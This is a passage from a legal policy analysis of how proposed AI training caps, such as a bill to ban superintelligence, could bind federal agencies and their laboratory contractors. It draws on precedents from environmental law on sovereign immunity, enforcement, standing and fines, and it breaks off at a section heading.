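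Even a better definition of "person" might not be enough to bind agencies. If the Navy trained a model for its own use, it could deny that the model was for use in interstate commerce. The bill's main prohibition is on deploying a model without taking part in the testing programme. It defines "deploy" as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so an agency that kept its model to itself would not be deploying it. The duty to take part in testing doesn't depend on deployment, so it would be more useful against an agency than the prohibition, if it applied to agencies at all.

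The gap is surprising because the bill directs the Energy Department to develop options for preventing or managing superintelligence, including "potential nationalization". If Congress chose that option, the bill's definition could exclude the country's most important AI developer.

The sponsors' summary of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the Sanders–Casar bill (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538), used the words "no person or entity". According to the libertarian magazine Reason, the introduced text is narrower: "no person may" develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any of six "precursor" traits of superintelligence. Unless the bill defines "person" to include federal agencies, the presumption that the word excludes the government would probably leave an agency's own cluster outside that ban.

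The rest of the scheme also seems written for companies. Sanders and Casar would punish individuals with up to 20 years in prison and entities with a "corporate death penalty", which makes little sense for the Department of Defense. According to Roll Call, firms would have to submit plans to the new department before developing a model and get its approval before releasing it to the public. A court would find few signs in provisions like these that Congress meant to include agencies.

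The verbs in the ban are much better. "Fund" would cover an agency that paid a company to train a forbidden model, and Reason reports that "deploy" includes internal use, which closes the loophole in S. 2938. But these verbs don't bind an agency that is not a "person", so a contractor could break the law by accepting a job that the agency could legally fund.

The bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. If the pause covers only private developers, federal agencies could be the only ones in the country allowed to train above 10²⁵ FLOP until then. The government would have an obvious reason to train such systems during the pause, and perhaps a reason to hire the department's staff slowly.

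Covering agencies would make the bill harder to pass, though. One of the six precursor traits is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, and Reason argues that current commercial models already have it by the sponsors' own description. If so, a ban that included agencies would stop them from using these models as well as training new ones. The defence and intelligence agencies would almost certainly ask for an exemption.

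Treaties, by contrast, bind states directly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would limit the scale of AI training in a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would cover government clusters from the start, because international law holds a state responsible for what its own agencies do.

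A treaty that covers agencies would not settle whether an American court could enforce it against them. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty obligation is not automatically enforceable as domestic law and that Congress usually has to pass a statute first. If that statute began "no person may", the United States could have promised other countries that its agencies would obey a cap that nobody at home could enforce against them.

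None of these proposals is law. When Sanders and Casar introduced their bill in September 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) said it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. The Democrats then won the November elections. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the bill is gaining support, although it is unclear whether moderate Democrats will back it. President Trump, who has resisted calls for more oversight, can still veto any bill the new majority passes.

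All pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors of both AI bills will have to reintroduce them. Casar has also suggested a "skinny bill" against AI that improves itself, which he thinks could attract some Republicans. This is a good time to fix the definition of "person", because adding a dozen words to a new bill is much easier than amending a statute after an agency has won in court.

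### When the operator is a company

Contractors run sixteen of the Energy Department's seventeen national laboratories. They employ the scientists, but the government usually owns the computers. The contractor at Los Alamos, for example, is Triad National Security, a company set up by the research organisation Battelle, the University of California and the Texas A&M University System.

A company of this kind is a "person" under any of the wordings above, so it has to obey the law in its own right. Working for the government does not make it part of the government. In *United States v. New Mexico* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed New Mexico to tax contractors that managed federal nuclear sites, because they were not tied closely enough to the government to count as its instrumentalities. That was a tax case, but it suggests that the word "instrumentality" in a federal-facility clause would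 not cover a laboratory's operator.

EPA describes its job under the Clean Water Act as ensuring that both federal facilities and their contractors comply. A contractor can be easier to fine than the agency it works for. The federal government's immunity protects the Energy Department from fines for past water pollution, but it does not automatically protect a company that runs one of the department's plants.

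Contractors have some defences of their own. Under *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor is generally not liable for doing what the government validly authorised and instructed it to do. In *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a contractor could not use this defence if it had broken federal law and gone against the government's explicit instructions.

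A training run on an agency's orders would fall between those two cases, because the contractor would have followed its instructions but still broken the cap. The result could depend on whether the cap covered the agency. If it did, the agency would have had no power to order the run, and the contractor could hardly claim valid authorisation. If the cap left agencies out, the order would look lawful, which would strengthen the contractor's defence.

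Congress sometimes protects contractors on purpose. In the Superfund law, the section on "response action contractors" in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* shields companies that clean up toxic sites from liability under federal law for harm caused by a release there, unless their own negligence or misconduct caused the release. Without this protection, few companies might take on the work. It is hard to see why Congress would want to offer similar protection to contractors who train a model above a legal limit.

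RCRA also protects any "agent, employee, or officer" of the United States from personal liability for civil penalties over official acts. Congress presumably meant individual officials, but a contractor that runs a laboratory could try to avoid penalties by arguing that it is the government's "agent". *New Mexico* would count against that argument. An AI statute could remove the doubt by stating that "agent" does not include a contractor.

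### Who ends up paying a contractor's fine

A fine on a contractor may still come out of public money. The Energy Department generally reimburses its laboratory operators for the cost of running the site and pays them a fee. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's general rulebook for contracts, a contractor normally cannot bill the government for a fine for breaking the law unless the violation resulted from following specific terms of the contract or a contracting officer's written instructions.

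This rule makes sense for pollution because it puts the cost on whoever made the decision. A contractor pays if it carelessly let a tank leak, but the department pays if it ordered the contractor to keep using the tank. Under a training cap, a contractor would probably refuse to start an unlawful run without written instructions, because those instructions would move the fine to the agency. The fine would then do little to deter the contractor, but its demand would leave a record of who ordered the run, which could help an investigator.

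The "corporate death penalty" would be weaker still against an operator like Triad, which exists to run one laboratory. If a court dissolved it, the Energy Department could hire another operator, which would probably keep most of the staff. The cluster and the agency that wanted the model would both remain.

### State rules aimed at federal contractors

States face an additional limit, which the Supreme Court applied in *United States v. Washington* (2022). Contractors employ most of the cleanup workers at Hanford, a former plutonium site in Washington State. In 2018 the state made it easier for these workers to claim workers' compensation by presuming that their work had caused certain illnesses. The law covered only people doing federal work at Hanford, so other workers in the state, including those in dangerous jobs, still had to meet the ordinary standard.

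Congress had already let states apply their workers' compensation laws on federal land "in the same way and to the same extent" as elsewhere. Washington argued that this waiver allowed its special rule, because the state could have passed a similar law for a dangerous private site. The Court unanimously disagreed. A state may not discriminate against the federal government or its contractors unless Congress clearly consents, and the Court read the waiver as consent only to equal treatment.

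Ohio had won an earlier case under the same waiver, *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988). Ohio's constitution gave workers extra compensation for injuries caused by an employer's breach of a safety rule. The Supreme Court allowed an award against the company running a federal uranium plant because that provision applied to every employer in the state.

The phrase in the Hanford case is almost the same as RCRA's, so a state would probably face the same limit if Congress copied RCRA's wording into a training cap. The state could apply a licensing law for all large clusters to a national laboratory, but it could not write a stricter one for national laboratories alone. Without a waiver, even the general law might fail, since a state normally cannot directly regulate work at a federal site, even if a contractor does it. A drafter who wanted to let states impose tougher rules on government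 AI would have to say so explicitly.

### Whether covering the operator is enough

A cap on "persons" would partly cover most national laboratories, because the company that runs the cluster would break the law if its staff trained a model above the limit, and a court could order it to stop. But whether the cap applied would depend on who did the work. The agency could have its own employees log in and start the run, and the company could then say that it had only kept the machines running. The agency could also move the job to a military cluster with no contractor.

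Some operators are state universities. The University of California runs Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, and Iowa State University runs Ames National Laboratory. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court applied to states the presumption that "person" excludes the sovereign, so a cap that left the word undefined might cover neither the federal owner nor the state operator of these laboratories.

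Private enforcement would also be difficult when a state university runs the laboratory. In *Regents of the University of California v. Doe* (1997), a man sued the university over a job at Lawrence Livermore, the weapons laboratory it then ran. The university kept its state immunity even though the Energy Department had agreed to cover the cost of any judgment. RCRA at least avoids the question of whether a state is a "person", because its definition has long included states and cities.

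The cap should therefore cover the owner and the operator separately, along with any agency that orders or pays for a run. EPA's hazardous-waste rules divide responsibility similarly. If one party owns a site and another runs it, the operator must obtain the permit, but the owner must also sign the application. A register of large clusters could require both signatures too. The Energy Department would then have signed a declaration of how the machines would be used before training began, and could not easily claim later that the contractor had acted alone.

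## Choosing who may enforce the rule against a federal agency

A cap that names the owner, the operator and the agency paying for a run still needs someone to enforce it. Environmental groups and the state of Ohio, not EPA, brought the main hazardous-waste cases against the weapons plants. The Justice Department maintained that EPA could not sue another federal agency.

### Why one agency cannot sue another

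In August 1983, an EPA regional office concluded in a memo that EPA could sue the Energy Department for violating RCRA. A House subcommittee chairman later asked whether this was right, and the Justice Department's *Ability of the Environmental Protection Agency to Sue Another Government Agency* (1985) answered that it was not.

The letter argued that two agencies under one president are not real opponents, an argument the department repeated in its 1989 opinion on the Air Force. If EPA and the Energy Department disagree, the president can tell one of them to give way. A judge who ruled on the disagreement would be doing the president's job, and might be hearing a staged dispute between two parts of the same client.

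The regional office had cited Supreme Court cases with federal officials on both sides. The Justice Department replied, as it would again in 1989, that someone in each case had a separate interest at stake. In two cases, a federal bank regulator had joined a merger dispute on the side of a bank that the department was suing. In another, Congressman Adam Clayton Powell was fighting for his own seat. The department knew of no case in which a court had agreed to decide a dispute between two agencies whose heads the president could dismiss at will. It also cited a Superfund case in which Shell had tried to bring in the Army as a defendant. The judge refused because the Army was part of the United States, which was already the plaintiff.

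The department accepted that agencies had to obey RCRA and objected only to enforcing it against them in court. This left EPA "largely confined to jawboning", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Enforcement of Environmental Laws at Federal Facilities* (1990). EPA could try to persuade an agency to comply, and then hope that states or private groups could enforce the resulting agreement.

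The best evidence against the department's position is that agencies do sue each other. In *Interagency Litigation and Article III* (2013), Mead, then a trial lawyer at the Justice Department, reviewed two centuries of such suits and called them "surprisingly common". In one, an agency accused another of stealing its vending machines. The department usually explains these suits by saying that the real opponent is a private party, but Mead thought this did not account for all of them. In his view, courts will hear an agency that has lost something like property or money, but generally not one that only disagrees about the public interest.

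Mead's theory would not help an AI regulator much. The regulator would be suing to uphold the cap in the public interest, and the Pentagon would reply that national defence is also in the public interest. Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, took the department's side in 2009 as an appeals court judge. In an opinion quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, he wrote that agencies in such disputes "are not adverse to one another" because they belong to one organisation with one chief executive.

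A more practical objection is that the president may not be a neutral judge. In a footnote to the 1985 letter, the department argued that a personal stake like Nixon's would disqualify a president from settling a dispute, but ordinary political considerations would not. In June 2026 President Trump directed military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On the department's reasoning, a president could issue that order and then settle a dispute over whether the Pentagon had gone too far.

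The Justice Department has held this position under presidents of both parties, and a drafter should assume that courts will accept it.

### Settling the dispute inside the executive branch

President Jimmy Carter set out how agencies should resolve these disputes in two executive orders. Under *Executive Order 12088* (1978), when EPA or a state accuses a federal agency of a pollution violation, the agency must promptly consult the accuser and propose a plan and timetable for its approval. If they cannot agree, the head of EPA tries to settle the dispute. If that fails, the dispute goes to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. The order sets no deadline for the director's decision and does not give anyone the right to enforce the order in court.

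*Executive Order 12146* (1979) requires agencies whose heads serve at the president's pleasure to take disagreements about what the law means to the Attorney General before going to court, unless a statute gives the decision to someone else. Other agencies are only "encouraged" to do so.

If a new Department of Artificial Intelligence objected to a Pentagon training run, the Attorney General would decide whether the cap covered it. Neither order would make the Pentagon pause the run in the meantime, so it might finish before the decision. A drafter could use the exception in Carter's second order by naming an official to decide such disputes within, say, three days. The president could still overrule that official, but would have to do so quickly rather than let the run finish first.

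EPA had trouble issuing orders to other agencies as well as suing them. In 1987 a Justice Department official told Congress that no agency had to obey another's order without first having a chance to contest it within the executive branch. Congress responded in the 1992 Act by adding section 6001(b) to RCRA, which lets EPA bring administrative enforcement actions, which it decides itself, against any federal agency. EPA must start these actions in the same manner and circumstances as it would against anyone else. The one privilege agencies get is a chance to confer with the head of EPA before an order becomes final.

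Congress's *Joint Explanatory Statement of the Committee of Conference* (1992) adds that if EPA would file a formal complaint against a company or city for a type of violation, it "must" do the same to a federal agency. This rule is useful to copy because a regulator can most easily avoid a fight with the Pentagon by not filing a complaint. The rule may still be hard to enforce. RCRA lets citizens sue EPA for neglecting a mandatory duty, but courts are reluctant to make a regulator bring a particular case.

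The Defense Department resisted these powers for years. In the dispute that led to the U.S. Department of Justice's 1997 opinion, it argued that letting EPA fine other agencies under the Clean Air Act would lead to lawsuits between them. The Justice Department answered, as it had in 1989, that the executive branch could settle such disputes without a lawsuit. An agency could ask EPA for a hearing, then take its complaint to the Attorney General or the president. Even if the Attorney General agreed with the penalty, he or she would only tell the agency that it was liable.

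The Justice Department's *EPA Assessment of Penalties Against Federal Agencies* (2000) settled a similar argument about underground fuel tanks. The Defense Department pointed out that after the Ohio case, Congress had rewritten RCRA's main waiver to mention fines but had not changed the section on tanks. The Justice Department answered that sovereign immunity does not apply when one federal body acts against another, so EPA did not need a waiver. EPA's authority came from section 6001(b), which covers the whole statute. A training cap therefore needs both a waiver for outside enforcers and a separate grant of power for the regulator.

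The same opinion approved a quicker procedure for minor breaches. An EPA inspector could issue a citation to a base, which could sign it and pay a small penalty. If the base refused, EPA withdrew the citation and decided whether to start a formal case. The Defense Department objected that formal penalties could be more than ten times as severe, so commanders would pay even when they had a good defence. The Justice Department saw nothing unlawful in that pressure. An AI regulator could use citations for late registrations and missing records, but not for a run that had already exceeded the cap.

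Superfund law has no equivalent of section 6001(b). Under a 1987 executive order, EPA needs the Attorney General's consent before it orders another agency to clean up a site under the main Superfund provision. Peters (1999), in *Yes, We Do Need a Clarification of the CERCLA Sovereign Immunity Waiver*, objected that Justice Department lawyers also represent the polluting agencies. An AI statute should directly give the regulator the power to issue orders, and state that the regulator needs no one's consent to use it.

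EPA's experience with the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) shows that the form of an order matters too. In November 1999 EPA issued a compliance order telling TVA to seek air-pollution permits for changes it had made at nine facilities. TVA, which can hire its own lawyers, went to court. In *Tennessee Valley Authority v. Whitman* (2003), a federal appeals court ruled that the order had no legal effect, because the statute unconstitutionally penalized disobedience of such orders even if nobody had proved the original violation. EPA could instead have sued, requested a prosecution or held a formal penalty hearing, and in any of these TVA could have contested the facts before an independent decision-maker. The Justice Department asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling and to consider whether two executive agencies could litigate against each other at all, but the Court declined to hear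 the case.

A regulator with only days to stop a run would be tempted to take the same shortcut. The statute could let it issue a temporary stop order immediately but guarantee a hearing within a few days. The agency's meeting with the head of the regulator should also happen within those few days, because the order cannot become final until they meet and may otherwise come too late.

The bar on suits between agencies therefore prevents a federal regulator from taking another agency to court, but it only weakens the regulator's power to issue orders. Most agencies will probably obey an order unless the president overrules it. The serious risk is a run that the president wants, because the president can tell the regulator to stand down. That would not make the run lawful, and an outsider with the right to sue could still challenge it.

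### Whether an independent regulator would do better

For most of the past century, Congress's standard way to keep a regulator at some distance from the White House was to put a commission in charge and let the president dismiss commissioners only for serious failings, such as neglect of duty. The Justice Department said in 1989 that even these commissions could not sue other agencies. Its 1985 letter had left some room to argue that a truly independent commission was different, because the letter's firmest claims concerned agencies whose heads the president could dismiss at will.

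In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court took away most of Congress's power to protect regulators from being removed by the president. President Trump had dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, because keeping them was "inconsistent with" his administration's priorities. The Court ruled six to three that he could. It held that the commission exercises executive power when it makes rules, decides cases and sues on behalf of the United States, so the president must be able to remove its members at will. An AI regulator would need the same three powers.

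The ruling directly covers only the Federal Trade Commission, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concluded that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of similar bodies at will. That would also seem to bring those bodies under the mandatory part of Carter's second order, so they would have to take legal disputes with other agencies to the Attorney General. On the same day, the Court upheld job protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition". A regulator that Congress created in 2027 would have no such tradition.

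President Trump had already tightened control over independent agencies through Executive Order 14215, *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025). The order makes the legal opinions of the president and the Attorney General binding on all executive branch employees. If the Attorney General decided that the word "person" in a training cap did not cover the Pentagon, the AI regulator could not take the opposite view in a regulation or court filing without permission. The order also lets OMB stop independent agencies from spending money on particular activities, where the law allows. A future president could revoke the order, but undoing *Slaughter* would take a constitutional amendment or a later Supreme Court decision.

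Congress still has some influence over how a commission works. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission can act. Both requirements make action harder, so their effect depends on what happens if the commission does nothing. If the commission must vote to stop a run, a president could protect the Pentagon by leaving seats empty. But if the cap forbids every run above the limit unless the commission votes for an exception, empty seats would leave the prohibition in place.

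A president could fill the regulator's seats with allies, or tell the Pentagon to go ahead without a vote. Skipping the vote would be an obvious breach, which an outsider could prove much more easily than a disputed count of FLOP. *Slaughter* and the 2025 order therefore weaken a federal regulator without making it useless, and they do not affect outside enforcers.

### What states can do that EPA cannot

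The president cannot tell Ohio's attorney general to drop a case. A state is also clearly a separate party from the United States, so a court has two real opponents before it. These advantages and EPA's weakness explain much of why states became the main outside enforcers of RCRA at federal sites.

The statute's design also helped. EPA can authorise a state to run its own hazardous-waste programme in place of the federal one. The state then issues permits, inspects sites and prosecutes violations under its own law, using staff who already do the same work at private plants. In 1990 a task force of state officials made a clear waiver of immunity its first recommendation to Congress, and the 1992 Act let states sue federal agencies under RCRA and collect fines.

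Agencies continued to resist where the wording was weaker. Peters, a lawyer in the Colorado attorney general's office, described an Air Force legal memo about Superfund cleanups. It advised against getting state permits for the sake of good relations with regulators, because state officials would then decide what the cleanup had to achieve. The Defense and Energy departments told Congress that the existing Superfund waiver was working well and that changing it could cause litigation and delay. Peters was representing one side, but the memo suggests that the Air Force cared about control as well as cost. She added that states with tight budgets often had to choose between suing and compromising.

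A state would need explicit permission from Congress to enforce a training cap against a federal agency, and Congress may be moving toward limiting state power over AI instead. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. Lau and colleagues report that the ban would cover the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI and apply general laws, such as privacy laws.

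This draft would rule out the RCRA model, in which each state runs its own programme, because a state cap on training is plainly a law about development. It would not obviously stop a state from suing under a federal cap, since the state would be enforcing federal law. A drafter who wants states to be able to bring such suits should say that no limit on state AI laws affects them.

Losing the RCRA model would still make it harder for states to sue. A state has a recognised interest in enforcing its own laws, so Ohio did not have to prove that Fernald's waste had injured it in some particular way. But a state suing under a federal law usually has to show an injury of its own. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let Massachusetts challenge EPA's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from cars, partly because rising seas threatened state-owned land. A state cannot sue the federal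 government simply to protect its citizens, as the Court repeated in *Haaland v. Brackeen* (2023).

States may also have less reason to act. Hazardous waste at Fernald threatened people in Ohio, but the main dangers of an oversized training run would not be concentrated near the site. The host state would get the jobs and construction money. The states most worried about the run might host no federal cluster, so the statute should let any state sue.

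### Who can show an injury

RCRA's citizen-suit section lets private parties sue a federal agency that is violating the statute, or whose waste may present an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. Private plaintiffs, like states, don't answer to the president. But they must have standing, which means showing that they have suffered or will soon suffer a concrete injury, that the defendant caused it, and that a court can remedy it. The Constitution imposes this requirement, so Congress cannot waive it, even with a statute that says "any person may sue."

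Someone living beside a leaking waste pit can usually show the injury needed to sue. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court found sufficient injury to residents who had stopped using a river because they reasonably feared a company's mercury discharges, even though nobody had proved that the discharges harmed the river. The result can also depend on trivial details. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), conservationists who hoped to visit endangered animals abroad lost because they had no definite plans to go. Mead complains that buying a plane ticket could have been enough to let them sue.

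A person who fears that a training run will produce a dangerous model can't point to a polluted well or a river they have stopped using. They would be injured only if the model turned out to be dangerous, someone misused it or lost control of it, and the harm reached them. The Supreme Court rejected a similar chain of possibilities in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), in which lawyers and journalists feared that the government would intercept their calls with foreign contacts. The Court required harm that was "certainly impending". Courts also tend to treat widely shared complaints as matters for Congress, which is a further problem for someone suing over a risk to everyone on Earth.

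Standing would therefore rule out most people who want to sue because they fear the model itself, but not necessarily people with a more ordinary injury. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people living near planned nuclear plants challenged a law that limited compensation after an accident. They had standing partly because the plants would warm the lakes they used, which had little to do with their legal argument. Neighbours of a government cluster might rely on its noise or the fumes from its generators. They would have to show that stopping the unlawful run would reduce the nuisance, and the agency would reply that the chips would do other work instead.

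A disclosure requirement may offer a better route to court. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court held that voters were injured when they could not get information about campaign spending that, in their view, the law required a group to disclose. Congress could require every agency to publish the total compute of each run above a certain size. If an agency did not publish a figure, a researcher or watchdog group that needed it for its work could argue that it had suffered the same kind of injury. Such an injury would let it sue for the information, but perhaps not to stop the run. A secret programme would probably claim an exemption from publishing anything.

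When a contractor operates a laboratory, private plaintiffs have another option. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens*, the Supreme Court held that Congress can let a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money, even if that person has suffered no injury. An engineer who saw a contractor break the cap could sue the company this way. The engineer could not sue the agency itself, because the United States would then be suing itself. Justice Clarence Thomas has questioned whether suits of this kind are constitutional.

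A federal regulator could pursue the contractor too, but it might have to do so in an ordinary court. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the Supreme Court recently held that in-house penalty hearings may violate the right to a jury trial, and that the effect on EPA is unsettled.

### Suits over short and finished runs

Even a plaintiff with standing would struggle if Congress copied the usual notice requirement. Pollution statutes generally make citizens give sixty days' notice before suing, so that the violator has time to comply. In that time, a cluster sustaining 10²⁰ FLOP per second could do more than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over five times the cap. RCRA lets citizens sue over hazardous-waste violations immediately after giving notice, and the law setting a training cap should do the same.

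Standing becomes harder again once a run has finished. In *Steel Company v. Citizens for a Better Environment* (1998), a firm had filed its toxic-chemical reports years late, but before an environmental group sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because any fines would go to the Treasury and do nothing for the group. The negotiators of the 1992 Act wanted federal agencies to pay for even a single past violation, and a state enforcing its own programme can collect such a fine. A private plaintiff needs a remedy that helps with a continuing injury, so the cap should let courts order an agency to delete a model, stop using it or publish the missing records.

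Outside plaintiffs would also depend on the regulator for evidence, because they cannot see how an agency uses its chips. An order from the regulator might give them what they need, and the Clean Air Act lets citizens sue a federal agency for violating certain EPA orders. But the U.S. Department of Justice noted in 1997 that the president could direct EPA to suspend or withdraw such an order even after a citizen had sued. A training cap should therefore let states and private plaintiffs sue for a breach of the limit itself, even if the regulator has issued no order or has withdrawn one.

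## Fines, criminal liability and whose budget pays

A state that wins in court against a federal agency still needs a penalty that the agency wants to avoid. In 1992, the U.S. Congress made federal agencies liable for hazardous waste fines that are "punitive or coercive in nature", whether the violation is isolated, intermittent or continuing. Making those fines deter an agency is harder, because any fine comes out of public money and Congress can refuse to release it.

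### What a violation costs

The word "isolated" matters most for a training cap, since a single run may be the whole violation. Congress explained in its conference statement that it chose this wording partly in response to *Gwaltney v. Chesapeake Bay Foundation* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that citizens could not sue under the Clean Water Act over violations that had entirely ended. But *Gwaltney* concerned that act's citizen-suit section, which allowed suits against anyone alleged "to be in violation", and RCRA's citizen-suit section still uses those words. The Clean Air Act now allows citizen suits over past violations, but only if the violator has repeated them. A training cap should let outsiders sue over a single finished run.

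RCRA's maximum fine is $124,426 a day for each violation if EPA imposes it in its own order, and $93,058 if a court does, according to the eCFR's *Statutory civil monetary penalties, as adjusted for inflation, and tables*. Congress originally set both at $25,000. Agencies normally raise these figures for inflation every January, but OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* kept the 2025 amounts in force because a government shutdown had stopped collection of the necessary price data. States set their own maximums for violations of their own laws.

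Daily fines suit a leaking waste pit but would work badly for a cap on training compute. A cluster that sustains 10²⁰ FLOP per second would take almost twelve days to reach a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP. If the run ended at 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the violation would have lasted little more than a day. On a faster cluster, the fine for the same excess would be even smaller.

The amount is also far too small. A cluster of that speed would need roughly 250,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would cost about $12 million a day to rent at $2 per chip per hour. RCRA's highest daily fine is about one per cent of that, so an agency could treat it as a minor running cost. A fine based on the number of operations above the cap, or on the cost of the whole run, would be harder to ignore.

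The 1992 Act also requires states to spend fines from federal agencies on environmental projects or enforcement, unless the state's constitution or a state law already in force in 1992 requires otherwise. This gives a state less reason to treat a military base as a source of general revenue. An AI statute could similarly reserve fines for inspecting clusters, although a regulator that depended on fines for its budget might become too eager to impose them.

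### Water and air

Congress has never made the same change to the Clean Water Act. Four months after the Ohio decision, an appeals court considered whether a purely federal permit made a difference. Environmental groups had sued the Interior Department over polluted water from the Leadville Tunnel in Colorado, whose permit came directly from EPA. The court still found no waiver for punitive fines, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Sierra Club v. Lujan* (1992).

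Drinking water has had better protection since 1996, when Congress copied most of RCRA's waiver into the Safe Drinking Water Act. Congress also gave EPA a separate power to fine federal agencies, now up to $49,848 a day for each violation, and let any interested person ask a court to review the penalty. Such review would be useful in an AI statute because an outsider could challenge a token fine against the Pentagon.

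Under the Clean Air Act, EPA can fine other federal agencies, but whether a state can fine them depends on where the base is. The dispute is over a sentence that Congress added to the citizen-suit section in 1977. Under that sentence, nothing in the section "or in any other law of the United States" stops a state from obtaining "any" judicial or administrative "remedy or sanction" against a federal agency under state air-pollution law.

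The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee, read this as a full waiver. Tennessee had fined the Army $2,500 after workers at an ammunition plant removed asbestos-covered pipes without giving notice and broke the state's handling rules. In the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Tennessee Air Pollution Control Board* (1999), the court reasoned that "any other law" includes the law of sovereign immunity. It added that state agencies can rarely impose coercive fines, so a waiver limited to those fines would give them almost nothing.

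In *City of Jacksonville v. Department of the Navy* (2003), the Eleventh Circuit reached the opposite conclusion, that the Clean Air Act does not waive immunity from fines for past violations. Jacksonville, Florida, had accused the Navy of more than 250 such violations and sought up to $10,000 for each. The court agreed that the 1977 sentence waived immunity but thought "remedy or sanction" might mean only coercive penalties. To resolve the ambiguity, it looked to the Act's federal-facility clause, which pairs "process" with "sanctions" just as the Clean Water Act does. It also noted that Congress had amended RCRA after the Ohio case without making the same change to the air and water statutes.

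Boes argued in *Waiver of Federal Sovereign Immunity and the Clean Air Act* that the Eleventh Circuit had misread both the statute and the Supreme Court. The Fourth Circuit sided with the Sixth in 2021, in *State of North Carolina v. United States of America* (reproduced on FindLaw). A coal-fired boiler at a Marine Corps air station had far exceeded its permit, and the Marines refused to pay a fine of $8,000 plus $472 in investigation costs. The majority held that "any" remedy means every remedy, including a punitive fine. One judge dissented on that point and would have followed the Eleventh Circuit.

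The Sixth and Fourth Circuits read the sentence more naturally, since the Eleventh accepted that it was a waiver but took the waiver's limits from a different section. But the Supreme Court has not resolved the split, and its rule on ambiguous waivers would favour the Navy. For now, a state can fine the Marine Corps for air pollution in North Carolina but cannot fine the Navy for the same thing in Florida. The 1992 Act's phrase "punitive or coercive" would have prevented the dispute, and a drafter can copy it.

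### Which budget pays

Even when Congress has fully waived immunity, an agency can pay a fine only from funds that Congress has allowed it to spend that way, because the Constitution forbids payments from the Treasury without an appropriation. The Comptroller General, who heads the GAO, has accepted since 1978 that agencies can pay local air-pollution fines from their appropriations, according to FindLaw's copy of the North Carolina opinion. An agency that does so has less money for its other work.

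A court judgment may instead be paid from the Judgment Fund, a permanent appropriation that covers many successful claims against the United States. The agency then loses no money unless Congress makes it repay the fund. Congress began requiring repayment for employment discrimination cases in 2002, because agencies had been able to lose them at no cost to their own budgets. A cap on AI training should also require repayment, and should charge the fine to the programme that ordered the training run.

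The effect of a fine also depends on who receives it. If the Army pays a fine to a state, the money leaves the federal government. If it pays EPA, the money goes to the Treasury, so the Army has less money but the federal government as a whole has the same amount.

### The heating plant at Fort Wainwright

These questions became a political fight in 1999, when EPA sought about $16 million from the Army over a coal-fired heating and power plant at Fort Wainwright in Fairbanks, Alaska. EPA alleged that the Army had failed to install, maintain or operate monitoring and pollution-control equipment on the boilers and had skipped required tests, according to AI Analytics' copy of EPA's case record, *U.S. Army, AK Garrison, Ft Wainwright, Ft Richardson (FF)*.

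Much of the $16 million represented money the Army had saved by delaying that equipment. EPA routinely recovers such savings from companies, because otherwise they could profit from breaking the law. The Army objected that a government body makes no profit, but an agency still has good reason to delay if it can spend the money on something else in the meantime. EPA's appeals board held in 2003 that such savings could count toward a federal agency's penalty, and EPA's *Federal Facilities Enforcement* lists later guidance confirming the policy.

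Senator Ted Stevens of Alaska, who chaired the Appropriations Committee, responded by adding a clause to the annual defence spending bill, according to CPEO (2000), a group that monitored military pollution. *Restriction on Fines* (Simon 1999) reported that the clause, Section 8149, barred the Defense Department from using that year's funds to pay any environmental fine unless the payment was "specifically authorized by law". The clause also covered environmental projects that a base agreed to carry out as part of a penalty. President Clinton signed the bill that October.

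The clause did not restore the military's immunity. The Department of Defense told the services in *Implementation of Section 8149 of the FY 2000 Defense Appropriations Act* (1999) that their duty to comply with environmental law was unchanged and that the department would ask Congress to authorise payments. The following year a Senate committee proposed a permanent rule requiring congressional approval for fines above $1.5 million, but Congress settled on a compromise. The resulting law authorised numerous fines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Cleanup and Environmental Programs*.

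The Fort Wainwright case ended in a penalty, but Congress had shown that it could make payment conditional through a few lines in a long spending bill, without amending any waiver. An AI statute could make fines payable from the agency's existing funds "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That wording would help against older restrictions, but a later Congress could still override it.

### Whether fining an agency deters anyone

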